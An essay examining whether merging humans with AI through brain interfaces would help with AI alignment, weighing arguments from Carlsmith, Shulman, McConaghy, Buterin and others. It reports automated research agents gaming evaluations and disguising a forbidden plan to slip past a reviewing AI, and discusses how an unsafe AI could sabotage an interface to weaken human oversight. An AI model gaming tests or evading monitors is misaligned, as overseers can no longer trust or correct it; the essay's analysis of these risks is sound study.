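Carlsmith uses the word "waystation" for an intermediate goal that makes the rest of the problem easier. One of his examples is access to "enhanced human labor", meaning human work of much higher quality than anyone can do now. Brain interfaces are one route to it, along with biological interventions and whole brain emulation. As he understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, favour a global pause on AI followed by enhanced human labour.

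He separates this from AI labour because enhanced people inherit human motivations by default. A developer has to train a new model to have acceptable motives and then find out whether the training worked. If a researcher already cares about other people, the hope is that she will still care about them after she becomes more intelligent.

Carlsmith qualifies this by arguing that an enhancement would lose much of its usefulness if it warped a person's values. Even intact human values might not be enough, because people are comfortable with each other largely because society limits what any individual can do. People have no long record of turning down the chance to seize power when they were likely to succeed. Carlsmith would not assume that an enhanced person was safe if that person had the same opportunities to take over as an advanced AI.

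He also points out that people are not especially "corrigible", a term for accepting correction or shutdown without resistance. Developers can at least try to train an AI to be corrigible, but few people would accept an implant if a committee could switch off their improved mind over any disagreement.

The forum essay *Existential risk of misaligned intelligence augmentation* considers who would get the enhancement. Anyone with the resources to develop it is probably already far more powerful than the average person, or even a small country. Such a person can communicate freely with the world, unlike an AI that its developer keeps confined. They might also think they know best and drop the safeguards, which could make the project faster and cheaper. *We have to Upgrade* supports enhancement but raises a similar concern about awful people gaining far more leverage, so it calls for people to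 become wiser as well as more powerful.

All of this applies to any form of enhancement. Merging adds a difficulty because only the human half of the pair inherits human values. If the AI does most of the reasoning, its motives matter too, and they come from training. A trustworthy AI would solve that problem, but the pair would then be safe largely because someone had aligned the AI. Carlsmith's reason therefore gives more support to an interface that improves the brain's own thinking than to one that connects the brain to a separate AI.

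### Better decisions at the start

The ten-generation example fits Shulman's view that enhancement would help mainly with early decisions, such as how to align the first AGI. In that example, when AI pulls ahead of the linked team, about half of the team's benefit comes from the first generation.

The dependency premise makes this benefit hard to obtain. If building the interface requires an AGI, people with implants cannot help align the first AGI and could start only with its successor.

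Even after a safe AGI had built the interface, developers would still have to make important decisions, including how soon to train a more capable model, who should have access to the existing one, and how far to rely on AI to check AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith uses "hand-off" to mean the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that automated alignment research is safe and of good quality. A premature hand-off might be irreversible, so even slightly better judgement among the few dozen people who made the decision could be very valuable.

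It is uncertain whether an interface would improve people's judgement. niplav suggests that interfaces could increase the quality and speed of human thought at least as much as writing or computers did. Shulman thinks large gains would be tricky to achieve in adults, because much of the variation in people's cognitive ability arises during early brain development, long before anyone would get an implant. Changing the genes that guide this development would take decades to have an effect. An implant might give an adult a better memory or quicker access to facts, but a person with both can still make a bad decision about when to trust an AI.

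### Letting the trusted AI do the work

Developers who have an AI they can trust could also ask it to do the safety work directly. Carlsmith calls this kind of strategy *AI for AI safety* in an essay of the same name. The term covers any plan that relies mainly on future AI labour to improve how civilisation handles the alignment problem and doesn't first require human researchers to make a radical advance in alignment.

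In the merging plan, the trusted AI designs a device, engineers build it, volunteers recover from surgery and learn to use it, and then the volunteers do alignment research. In the direct plan, the AI starts on the research at once. Suppose that the AI would produce a units of research per year, that the linked people would produce m, and that they would have to wait F years for the interface out of a total of W. The linked people do more research than the AI only if

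m(W − F) > aW.

If the window lasts 2.5 years and trials take two of them, merged humans would have only six months to work, so they would have to be more than five times as productive as the AI to get more done than it does over the whole window. Carlsmith notes that any enhancement that still relies on biological brains keeps their limits on speed and scale, while developers can run many copies of an AI at once.

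This comparison is a little unfair to merging, because a developer could pursue both plans at once, assigning some copies of the AI to alignment and others to the brain interface. But the interface adds little if the direct plan works. If that plan fails, advocates of merging have to explain why people with the interface would succeed where the AI had failed. Carlsmith asks for the same explanation from anyone who favours enhanced humans in case AI at the level of the best human researchers cannot solve alignment.

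#### An experiment with automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested part of the direct plan in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They built AI agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, reward hacking and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

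For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests, and the agents posted the results to a shared forum so they could build on each other's ideas.

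The score for a test was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

On a test where 1 is a perfect score, a method that raised a model from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one test, so an agent could not win by making a model much more honest on one test and no better on another. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and they did not let the agents copy behaviour from a stronger model.

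The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never been told about. The methods the researchers selected for further study still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When an automated auditor tested the models in simulated conversations, these methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. The reductions were partial, though. In the sycophancy runs that Chen and colleagues used to see which parts of the system mattered, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

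The human comparison group was 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

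Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from luck. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and better resources, might have done better.

Another result is more damaging to the merging plan, because it found that human ideas made no difference to the agents' performance. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. If experienced researchers' ideas don't help the agents on problems like these, a faster connection between researchers and agents probably wouldn't either.

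Chen and colleagues also tried something close to having one generation of AI align the next. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best of more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8. However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%.

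#### Where people might still be needed

The experiment covers problems that researchers already know how to measure. The method requires a test for each failure, and Chen and colleagues expect that new or rare failures in more capable models will often lack one. They didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Failures that appear only after an AI has worked for days would also take much longer to study than those in the experiment, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

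The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Some built training data that imitated the tests, and some tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed their code. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues don't think the agents were trying very hard to avoid detection. A builder that was safe at its level wouldn't cheat in harmful ways, so these agents only partly represent the builder that the redundancy premise assumes.

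*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* covers the work this experiment leaves out. It calls a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success, and its main concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. An example is deciding how much a good score on an honesty test reveals about what a much more capable model would do with real power. An AI trained on human verdicts would learn the humans' mistakes along with their good judgement.

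An enhanced person could contribute most here. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. Someone with better judgement might design a test for a danger that others had missed. But an advocate of merging would still have to show that a link to an AI improves judgement more than reading the AI's report and arguing with it would.

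The advocate could also answer that people might trust an AI to do neuroscience without trusting it to do alignment research. Carlsmith gives the example of a narrow "scientist AI" that helps people reach some form of enhanced human labour. Alignment research can involve computer security, game theory and human psychology, which would all be useful to an AI trying to escape control. An AI that worked only on materials or surgery might not need to know about them. But Carlsmith notes that today's leading models have already learned about these subjects from internet text, so developers would have to train the narrow AI quite differently to get the full benefit.

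An AI that is supposed to know little about people is poorly suited to building a merging interface. To write ideas into a brain, it would have to learn how brains represent them, and so learn human psychology in unusual detail. The narrow AI would be a better choice for designing a read-only device or improving the electrodes.

The redundancy premise, that a safe builder makes merging unnecessary, therefore holds only if the builder or other tools people already have can deal with later systems at least as well as merged people could. The 2026 experiment supports this condition for known and measurable failures, but does not settle it for dangers that nobody has learned to measure.

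### Emulation as the better use of the same AI

A trustworthy AI that could build an interface might also be able to build something more useful. Shulman thinks advanced AGI could quickly develop whole brain emulation, and that emulation would probably be far more potent than an interface. An emulated researcher would run on computer hardware, so developers could speed her up, copy her and gradually enhance her. Carlsmith knows of no other form of enhanced human labour that escapes the limits of biology.

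If 50 copies of one researcher ran at 20 times normal speed, they would do 1,000 researcher-years of work in a year. An interface that doubled a person's output would need 500 users to match that. These figures are only illustrative. The 500 users would at least begin with different opinions, whereas the copies would share the original researcher's blind spots.

The case for trusting emulations is the same as for other enhanced humans. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports on a meeting of about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders in Berkeley, where one group discussed emulation's potential to produce superhuman minds that were "aligned by default". Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford argued there that a successful emulation should start with the values of a biological human, so nobody would have to specify them. She was less sure that the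 values would last. If emulations can copy themselves, those whose values make them copy more often will become more common, even if no individual emulation's values change. Avramidou thought people could shape the emulations' environment to encourage good outcomes.

Carlsmith would not count an emulation as human labour if it failed to preserve the person's motives. He would treat it as another AI and ask, as with any AI, whether it was aligned.

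An accurate emulation is a long way off without help from advanced AI. Rao describes how Harvard and Google reconstructed one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue. The tissue contained about 50,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the connections between neurons, and the reconstruction produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. A whole brain is more than a million times larger, and even a complete map of its connections would still have to be turned into a working model, a step that Randall Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation calls the "translation challenge".

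#### The danger of partial success

Emulation research could also make the original problem worse. Shulman warned that researchers might understand pieces of the brain, such as the algorithms in the small columns of neurons that repeat across the cortex, before they could emulate a particular person. AI developers could use that knowledge to build a neuroscience-inspired AGI that would not have that person's values.

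An emulation project would pass through many such stages. It would have to work out how single neurons behave, then how groups of them compute, and how they change as a person learns. Each advance could make an AI more capable, but only a nearly complete emulation would have a recognisably human character. The project could therefore do harm for most of its duration and become useful only at the end, and it might well stall before then.

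Researchers would be tempted to use machine learning to fill the gaps in what they could measure. This might make the model work, but it would be easier to find a substitute that performed well than one that thought as the original person did. The more they relied on such substitutes, the less reason they would have to expect the model to have human values.

A team would struggle to keep its results secret until it finished, because the project would need many specialists and probably many years. A trusted AI might make secrecy easier by doing the work faster and with fewer people. The objection is also weaker if AGI already exists, as it might in the case the redundancy premise describes, because the leading developer would gain less from knowing how the brain learns. Its competitors could still use the knowledge to catch up, though, and their systems are among those the enhanced people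 are meant to guard against.

Merging has this problem too. An interface that exchanged thoughts with an AI would require some knowledge of how the brain represents them, and would record activity from far more neurons than anyone can today. Patrick Mineault of the research institute Mila told the Berkeley workshop that there might soon be enough neural recordings to train large general models of the brain. A company that built such interfaces would own an exceptional collection of these recordings. But an interface doesn't have to reproduce the way neurons learn, because the user's brain already does the learning. Building one would therefore probably reveal less about how the brain works than a serious attempt at emulation.

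People who work on neurotechnology disagree about whether interfaces are the best route. Andrew Payne of the neuroscience organisation E11 Bio told the workshop that interfaces could keep humans involved in exploring ways to align AGI. Rao's report, however, calls them expensive, time-consuming and high-risk for this purpose. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to count on AI-assisted emulation or on a pause long enough for slower kinds of enhancement, since both would probably require developers to hold back for a long time.

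### Merging as insurance

So far "safe" has meant that the builder really is safe. In practice, people would have only evidence of its safety, and might conclude that it was 95% likely to be safe. A human check that could catch an unsafe AI would then be worth having, just as it is worth insuring a house that probably won't burn down.

Let p be the probability that the AI is unsafe, and L the loss if nobody notices. An ordinary team of human reviewers would catch a fraction u of unsafe AIs, and a linked team would catch a fraction m. The interface also has a cost K, which includes surgical injuries and safe models that the team wrongly rejects. It is worth having as insurance if

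p(m − u)L > K.

The term m − u matters because the alternative to a linked team is an unlinked one. Human oversight may be very valuable, but the benefit of merging is only the improvement it makes to that oversight. If p is 5%, ordinary reviewers catch 40% of unsafe AIs and linked reviewers catch 60%, the chance that an unsafe AI gets through is 3% with ordinary reviewers and 2% with linked ones. A reduction of one percentage point is a large benefit if L is the loss of human control over the future.

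#### Whether the check is independent

The calculation assumes that the interface works equally well whether or not the AI is safe. This is doubtful if the AI built it. People need the insurance only if the AI is unsafe, and an unsafe AI may have given them a faulty interface.

Let g be the probability that, if the AI is unsafe, the interface is compromised in a way that stops the reviewers from noticing. The linked team then catches only m(1 − g) of unsafe AIs. With the same figures and g = 50%, it catches 30%, and the chance of missing an unsafe AI rises from 2% to 3.5%, which is worse than with ordinary reviewers. In general, linked reviewers do better than ordinary ones only if

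g < 1 − u/m,

which here means that g must be below one third. Tests of the device can lower g, but an intended fault could escape them.

False confidence would add to the harm. Reviewers who approved the AI and believed their interface was independent would put the remaining chance that the AI was unsafe at about 2%. With g = 50%, the true figure would be about 3.6%, and they might give the AI more power than they would have without implants.

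The check can lose its independence even without sabotage. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of ten research papers that all suggest the next AI is not scheming. If they rely on the same mistaken assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers would be. AI systems with the same training tend to make correlated errors, and human reviewers already share some biases. Linking all the reviewers to one partner AI would give them another shared source of error, so a hundred linked reviewers might be little better than one.

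An honest builder could cause this by trying to please its users. If it adjusted the interface until reviewers reported that the AI's explanations felt clear and convincing, it might make wrong explanations feel convincing too. The reviewers would then approve more of the AI's work and believe they understood it better.

Several precautions would make the check more independent. Human engineers or another developer's AI could build the interface. The reviewers could use a partner AI unconnected to the system they were judging. They could also keep an old, well-tested interface when a new model appeared, instead of letting that model or a closely related one redesign it. However, an interface from generation 0 may be of little help in understanding a model from generation 3.

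A read-only interface would be safer than one that could write to the reviewers' brains, though it would offer less help with thinking. Jan Kirchner, who later worked on the 2026 experiment, warned at the Berkeley workshop that people might still face risks with a direct connection to AI.

The simplest precaution is to have reviewers with and without implants judge the same models separately. If those with implants approve a model that the others reject, they may have understood something the others missed, or the interface may have impaired their judgement. Someone without an implant would have to decide which explanation is correct.

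## Whether merging would preserve human influence

Reviewers with implants are worth having only if some AI might be unsafe. But even if every AI did what its developers intended, people could end up with no say in the world, like the house cat in Musk's comparison. Some advocates want merging mainly to prevent this.

On this reply, the redundancy premise is false for a new reason: even without hostile AI, people would need to merge with AI to keep taking part in decisions. Here, a person has influence over a decision if it would have gone differently had they wanted something else. A cat may be comfortable without having any influence in this sense. Intelligence doesn't guarantee influence either, because a person could belong to an extremely capable system that would do the same thing whatever they wanted.

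### Losing influence without an enemy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence to AI in small steps, without any sudden advance or any AI trying to seize power. The main reason, quoted by thezvi in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is that almost every role in society will have a more competitive machine alternative. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, applies this to the economy, culture and nation-states. For example, a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a practical reason to keep them reasonably content. That reason is much weaker if AI produces nearly all the wealth, even if elections continue.

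David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth that followed. Kings began with absolute power and became figureheads. A merged person could likewise be formally in charge of an AI and still decide very little.

*Gradual Disempowerment* concludes by calling for research, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and ways to strengthen human influence. Merging might be one of those ways, but a law that reserved certain decisions for people might also strengthen human influence without requiring surgery.

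*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. This assumption also matters for merging. People may keep their influence without an interface if AI stops improving, but if it keeps improving, an interface that gives them a fixed advantage will eventually not be enough to preserve that influence.

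### Buterin's case for a faster connection

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, argued for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his late 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The term means speeding up technology that protects people without putting a central authority in charge of them. According to ForkLog, he sees brain interfaces as a possible first step toward closer cooperation between people and computers, in a future where people are more than pets.

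Buterin argues that a brain interface would shorten the loop between a person and a computer from seconds to milliseconds and give people more control over powerful AI, so that they keep "meaningful agency" over the world (FXStreet, 2023). According to CryptoSlate, he also argues that augmentations closely tied to a human user are less risky than a superintelligent AI that operates independently of people.

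A faster loop saves only the time spent communicating. If someone needs ten seconds to think and two to type, an instant connection reduces the total from twelve seconds to ten. The remaining ten seconds are human thought, which Shulman considers the bottleneck. To shorten them, an interface would have to speed up the person's thinking or let the AI do more of it, and in the second case the person may lose the agency that Buterin wants to protect.

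Wiblin, introducing an interview with Buterin for 80,000 Hours, said he suspected that merging was a "vain hope". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* is more optimistic, saying it is hard to imagine people keeping their "collective grasp on the world" without new technology, including a faster fusion of human and machine. It describes the breakthroughs needed as distinct from AGI but no doubt related to it, which is compatible with the dependency premise.

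### A mind that is mostly machine

The entrepreneur Trent McConaghy has developed the influence reply further than most, in a plan he calls "bci/acc", short for brain-computer interface accelerationism. In *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he finds fault with each of the other responses to superintelligence he considers. He rejects accepting AI as the next stage of evolution because humanity wants a role in the future, and he rejects slowing AI down because there are "no actual brakes". He concludes that people need hardware that can compete with the AI's.

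McConaghy's plan starts with a silicon "co-brain" that has at least a hundred times the storage and computing power of the biological one. At first a slow connection keeps most of that power out of reach. As bandwidth increases, the silicon part catches up with the biological part and then becomes far more powerful. "Remember, it's all still you!" McConaghy writes at this stage. After that, market forces and the risk from AI push the person from a mixture of biology and silicon to silicon alone.

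If B is the power of the biological part and S that of the silicon part, the biological share of the whole is

share = B / (B + S).

When the biological and silicon parts are equally powerful, the biological part's share is half. When the silicon part is a hundred times as powerful, that share is about 1%, and at the end of the plan it is zero.

McConaghy says someone merged with a co-brain is still the same person because people are "natural born cyborgs", and a bicycle or a keyboard becomes part of whoever uses it. But only the rider chooses a bicycle's route. A co-brain that does 99% of the thinking would also propose routes, compare them and predict how the rider would feel about each. Someone could experience all of this as their own thinking, as Musk hopes, without having changed any of the results.

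The last step of the plan suggests a test. If the silicon part would carry on exactly as before without the brain, the brain had already lost its influence. McConaghy could reply that the silicon part had by then taken over the person's aims and memories, so the person was still making the decisions. He would then need evidence that the machine had preserved this person, just as an emulation project would.

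McConaghy may be content with less than that. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)* (2024), he hopes that some of the intelligences that exist a century from now will have a human history. In another set of slides, he expects some future minds to originate in AI, some in humans and some in a mixture of the two. But a mind that originated in humans may no longer be under human control.

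McConaghy proposes that a high-bandwidth link would let the person stay in control. He told The Jim Rutt Show that if the brain and the silicon side communicated only at the speed of language, the silicon side could become much more powerful than the person and badly misaligned. A faster link would let the brain correct it continuously. He compares this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train an AI on people's judgements of its answers. With the brain link, each person would train their own AI in real time.

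More feedback would help with mistakes the person can recognise, but not much with a plan they can't follow, because they would be approving it based on a summary or a feeling that it was good. McConaghy's mechanism therefore relies on people being able to judge a partner a hundred times as powerful as they are.

#### Whether a small part can steer

In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with AGI, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy cite the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who argued that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that merging the two would be pointless. The biological part would be insignificant, and the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AGI.

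McConaghy and de Garis both expect the machine part to become vastly larger than the biological part. McConaghy regards the whole as an enlarged person, while de Garis regards it as an AI with a small biological attachment.

A small part of a system can control a much larger one, so processing power alone doesn't settle the disagreement. A helmsman supplies almost none of the power that moves a ship but still decides where it goes. Similarly, the biological part could do 1% of the computing and have most of the influence if the machine took its aims from the person and kept doing so as it grew. Such a machine would be an aligned partner AI, which niplav says people must already have before merging is any use. So an advocate who says that merging is about influence and not safety still has to solve the problem of aligning the partner AI.

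Sotala and Yampolskiy think de Garis's claim depends on how people extend the brain. An extension that had the same basic architecture as the brain and gradually became integrated with it might leave the person roughly human-like, with their original values. But connecting the brain to programs that work very differently could change how the brain works. Even smaller differences might lead people to adopt "cyborg values" that ordinary humans don't share.

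Competition could push people toward the less human-like kind. The survey describes a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which people hand over more and more of their skills to external modules that aren't conscious, until they no longer experience anything. Those who accepted modules that also changed their values could outcompete even uploaded minds that refused such modules. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that the human mind evolved for an environment quite unlike a digital one, so people could stay competitive with AGI only by becoming very different from humans.

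Advocates of merging therefore have more reason to expect a person's values to survive if the extension closely resembles the brain, but that resemblance may make it harder for the person to keep up with systems built without that restriction.

### How long people could keep up

Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, supports linking brains to computers, but Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he accepts de Garis's argument and thinks such links would let people keep pace with AGI for only a couple more decades. Shulman's estimate is "a few weeks or months". He reasons that AI research would quickly improve the AI while the brain stayed much the same, so human-AI cyborgs would become "basically AI systems".

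niplav's argument about constant factors can be used to compare these estimates. If an interface makes people g times as capable, once and for all, and AI capability doubles every D months, AI growth cancels the gain after

t = D · log₂(g) months.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that the length of task AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. The table uses that rate and a rate one third as fast.

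| One-time human gain | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 1 year |
| 10 times | 13 months | 3.3 years |
| 100 times | 27 months | 6.6 years |

The four-month figure measures how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that AI completes at a given success rate, not how intelligent the AI is. An AI that progresses from two-hour tasks to four-hour tasks is not twice as intelligent, and it may not have twice as much influence. Similarly, a person who works twice as fast can't necessarily do tasks twice as long. The table therefore shows how exponential growth overtakes a fixed gain, but it doesn't predict when that will happen.

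At the four-month doubling rate, keeping up with AI takes a gain of about 19% for one month and 68% for three months, so Shulman's estimate is roughly what one would expect from a modest interface. A single gain would have to be about a million-fold to last 20 years, even if AI doubled only once a year. Kurzweil's couple of decades would require much slower AI progress or interfaces that also kept improving.

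An advocate can choose the second option. McConaghy believes that whatever silicon touches improves exponentially, and if people could upgrade their half of the partnership every few months, g would grow along with the AI. He could also point out that a merged person has the AI's abilities as well as their own, and so is always at least as capable as the AI.

#### The human as the bottleneck

niplav explains why the pair might fall behind anyway. While the AI is less capable than the person, the AI is what limits the pair. Once it surpasses people at most of the work, the human becomes the limit. The two think at different speeds, and someone or something has to translate the AI's increasingly alien ideas into human concepts. Companies could then do better with AI that had no human part.

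Suppose a project would take a person 100 hours, and an AI works a hundred times as fast. The AI alone would finish in one hour. If the person keeps 5% of the work, such as setting goals and approving plans, that part still takes five hours. The AI does the other 95% in 0.95 hours, so the pair needs 5.95 hours, about six times as long as the AI alone.

If an interface makes the person ten times as fast, their part takes half an hour and the pair finishes in 1.45 hours, which is nearly competitive. But if the AI also becomes ten times as fast, it finishes alone in a tenth of an hour, while the pair needs 0.595 hours. The pair is again about six times slower, so the person's tenfold improvement has not made it more competitive.

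The pair could catch up by giving the person less to do. If the person did only 0.1% of the work, the interface would make the delay very small, but the person would approve only the broadest choices. Those choices might still give the person a great deal of influence if they determined everything else and the person understood them, but they would give very little if the AI had prepared the options so that only one was sensible.

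A reader of *We have to Upgrade* mentioned "cyborg periods". In each field, people are at first better than AI, then a person working with AI is better than AI alone (the cyborg period), and finally AI alone is best. Merging could be valuable during the cyborg period, and a better interface might make it longer. The period would also end at different times in different fields, so people might remain useful in politics after they had stopped being useful in engineering.

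Competition matters less where speed isn't decisive. A country could require a human decision before anyone launched a missile or passed a law, and accept the delay. But people can make such decisions without implants. The influence reply works only if there are decisions that an unaided person would be too slow or too confused to make but a merged person would not, and if competitors would tolerate the delay that remains.

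### Whose influence would survive

"Human influence" could mean that everyone keeps some say, or that a few people with the best implants run everything. Musk's hope that billions of people would merge is about the first meaning. McConaghy told The Jim Rutt Show that millions or billions of people need the technology, and that companies could begin with popular devices worn outside the skull so that users would later accept implants.

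According to CryptoSlate, Buterin worries that augmentation may be irreversible and may give more power to people who already have it. He would prefer that an open-source movement focused on security lead the work, instead of closed companies and venture capital funds. Outsiders could then inspect the device, but they would have no say over who could afford the operation or who ran the AI connected to it.

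Buterin also described to 80,000 Hours how a small lead can grow. If all AIs improve exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away. Merged people could pull ahead in the same way if their improved minds helped them make further improvements.

If capability A grows in proportion to its own square (dA/dt = kA²), for example, a group that starts at 1.1 will reach 110 by the time a group that starts at 1 reaches 10. The 10% lead becomes an elevenfold lead, whereas under exponential growth it would stay at 10%. Nobody knows whether human enhancement would follow either curve, but an advocate who relies on rapid self-improvement to keep up with AI also has to explain how latecomers would keep up with the first users.

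#### Interfaces and permanent dictatorship

The 2020 EA Forum post that Shulman replied to considers the worst case, in which the people whose influence survives are dictators. With read access, a government could detect dissent before anyone acted on it. With write access, it could punish a disloyal thought with pain or replace anger at the state with affection. The post argues that such a dictatorship might never fall. Democracies could still become dictatorships, but dictatorships could no longer be overthrown from within, so their number would grow over time.

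It gives a deliberately cautious estimate of the risk over 100 years by multiplying five probabilities:

- a 70% chance that companies develop the relevant interfaces and large numbers of people use them;
- a 30% chance that some countries then use them to control a large part of their population;
- a 5% chance that this kind of rule spreads to all the major powers;
- a 90% chance that it then reaches practically everyone;
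- a 90% chance that it lasts as long as humanity does.

The result is

0.70 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.0085,

or about 0.85%, which the post rounds to 1%. A less cautious set of figures gives 5.4%. The post claims only moderate confidence that its estimates are right to within a factor of ten.

Shulman criticised two of the factors. He thought 70% was too high for development, because he expected AGI to come first, and 5% was too low for global spread. The post relies on nuclear weapons preventing conquest, but Shulman pointed out that a large state with a lead in AI or space colonisation could come to dominate without conquering anyone, by growing faster than the others.

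These corrections work in opposite directions. If the chance of development were 35% and the chance of spread 10%, the total would still be 0.85%. Shulman gave no replacement figures, so his comments leave the total uncertain but don't show whether it is too high or too low.

He also questioned the claim that only dictatorships could make themselves permanent. A free society could have its security forces swear binding oaths to human rights and constitutional government, and use openly inspected interfaces to confirm that the oaths were sincere. Another reader, who had done a PhD at a brain research institute, doubted that thought control would ever be completely effective. People might learn to think forbidden thoughts in ways the device didn't recognise, and a decoder might have to adapt to each person.

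The estimate is about interfaces in general, but merging in Musk's sense would put links that can read from and write to the brain in billions of people, which is all the equipment a dictator needs. The post says that integrating people with AI might be "entirely compatible with global totalitarianism". It also predicts that governments will distrust foreign devices and have their own built, some of them with access for the state. An open-source design in one country would not protect people in another whose government required a different model.

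A merging plan could keep humans in charge of AI and still take influence away from most people. To remedy their loss of relevance, it would have to leave each user able to refuse the brain interface, disconnect from it and disagree with whoever operates it, none of which depends on the interface's bandwidth.

### Proving that a treaty is being kept

Shulman suggested using brain interfaces to verify an AGI treaty, which would not require merging. In his 2020 comment, he wrote that leaders could use a device that reliably read minds to prove that they had no illegal weapons programme, or that nobody was subverting a joint effort to build AGI with agreed objectives. He called this "potentially an enormous factor". Another commenter imagined leaders stating twice a day, under a lie detector, that they had never intended to break the treaty.

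This would protect human influence by helping governments agree on how fast to develop AI. Unmerged people would still make the decisions, no AI would have to share anyone's thoughts, and the leaders would not need to become more intelligent.

The device would have to be very accurate, though. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a leader is cheating, and that the test catches 90% of lies and wrongly accuses 5% of honest people. If the leader passes, the chance of cheating falls to about 1.2%, which would be reassuring. If the leader fails, it rises only to 67%, so one accusation in three would be false. A government that abandoned the treaty after every failed test would sometimes restart the race because of a faulty reading. Repeating the test would help only if its errors were independent.

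Shulman doubted that such a device would be easy to build. Engineers can calibrate a decoder for the optic nerve because they know what the eye is looking at, and the early stages of vision are similar between people. But each brain develops its own way of representing complex thoughts, so engineers might have to train the decoder on the leader being tested, who could sabotage the training. A leader might also honestly deny a project that subordinates had kept secret, so inspectors would have to test the people who ran the laboratories as well.

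If AGI arrives before such a device, as Shulman expected, leaders could not use the device to enforce a treaty against building the first AGI, though they might use it to enforce a treaty about its successors.

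## The objection applied to four proposals

The circularity objection defeats a merging plan if the dependency premise, the redundancy premise, and either the trust premise or the lateness premise are true of it. A plan avoids the dependency premise if people can build the interface without advanced AI, but it may still fail because another company's AI could become dangerous first or the partner AI could have aims of its own.

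### Neuralink: people build the link first

Neuralink has two stated purposes. Its website says the implant is meant to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs". Musk gave the other in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he described the company's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis". *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes both purposes and his claim that such a symbiosis would lead to an AI "that is better for humanity". He didn't tell the court how, and the fullest explanation is still his description of a third layer to Urban in 2017.

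The objection does not apply to the medical purpose, since a paralysed person benefits from controlling a computer whatever happens to AI. It does apply to Musk's other purpose, reported in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026), of raising production so that humans can keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry.

People build Neuralink's present device with the help of narrow models, so the dependency premise is false for that device. But every use that Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (2025) describes, from moving cursors and robotic arms to playing shooting games, needs only read access. Vance writes in *The Merge*, a profile of the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the implant only reads the movements he intends.

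Neuralink's closest project to write access is Blindsight, which is meant to send images straight to the visual cortex of blind people. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* reports that the company expected its first patient by the end of 2026. Vision is one of the easier things to write, because engineers know which picture they want the patient to see and the patient can tell them what appeared, whereas they have no comparable specification for an idea. Even complete success with Blindsight would therefore leave open whether people can build a merging interface without more capable AI.

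#### Musk's own dates

Musk told the court that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as 2027, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports. DJ Seo, Neuralink's president, hopes to put a chip in an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030, according to International Business Times UK. If both are right, the first healthy user will get an implant about three years after AI becomes smarter than any human.

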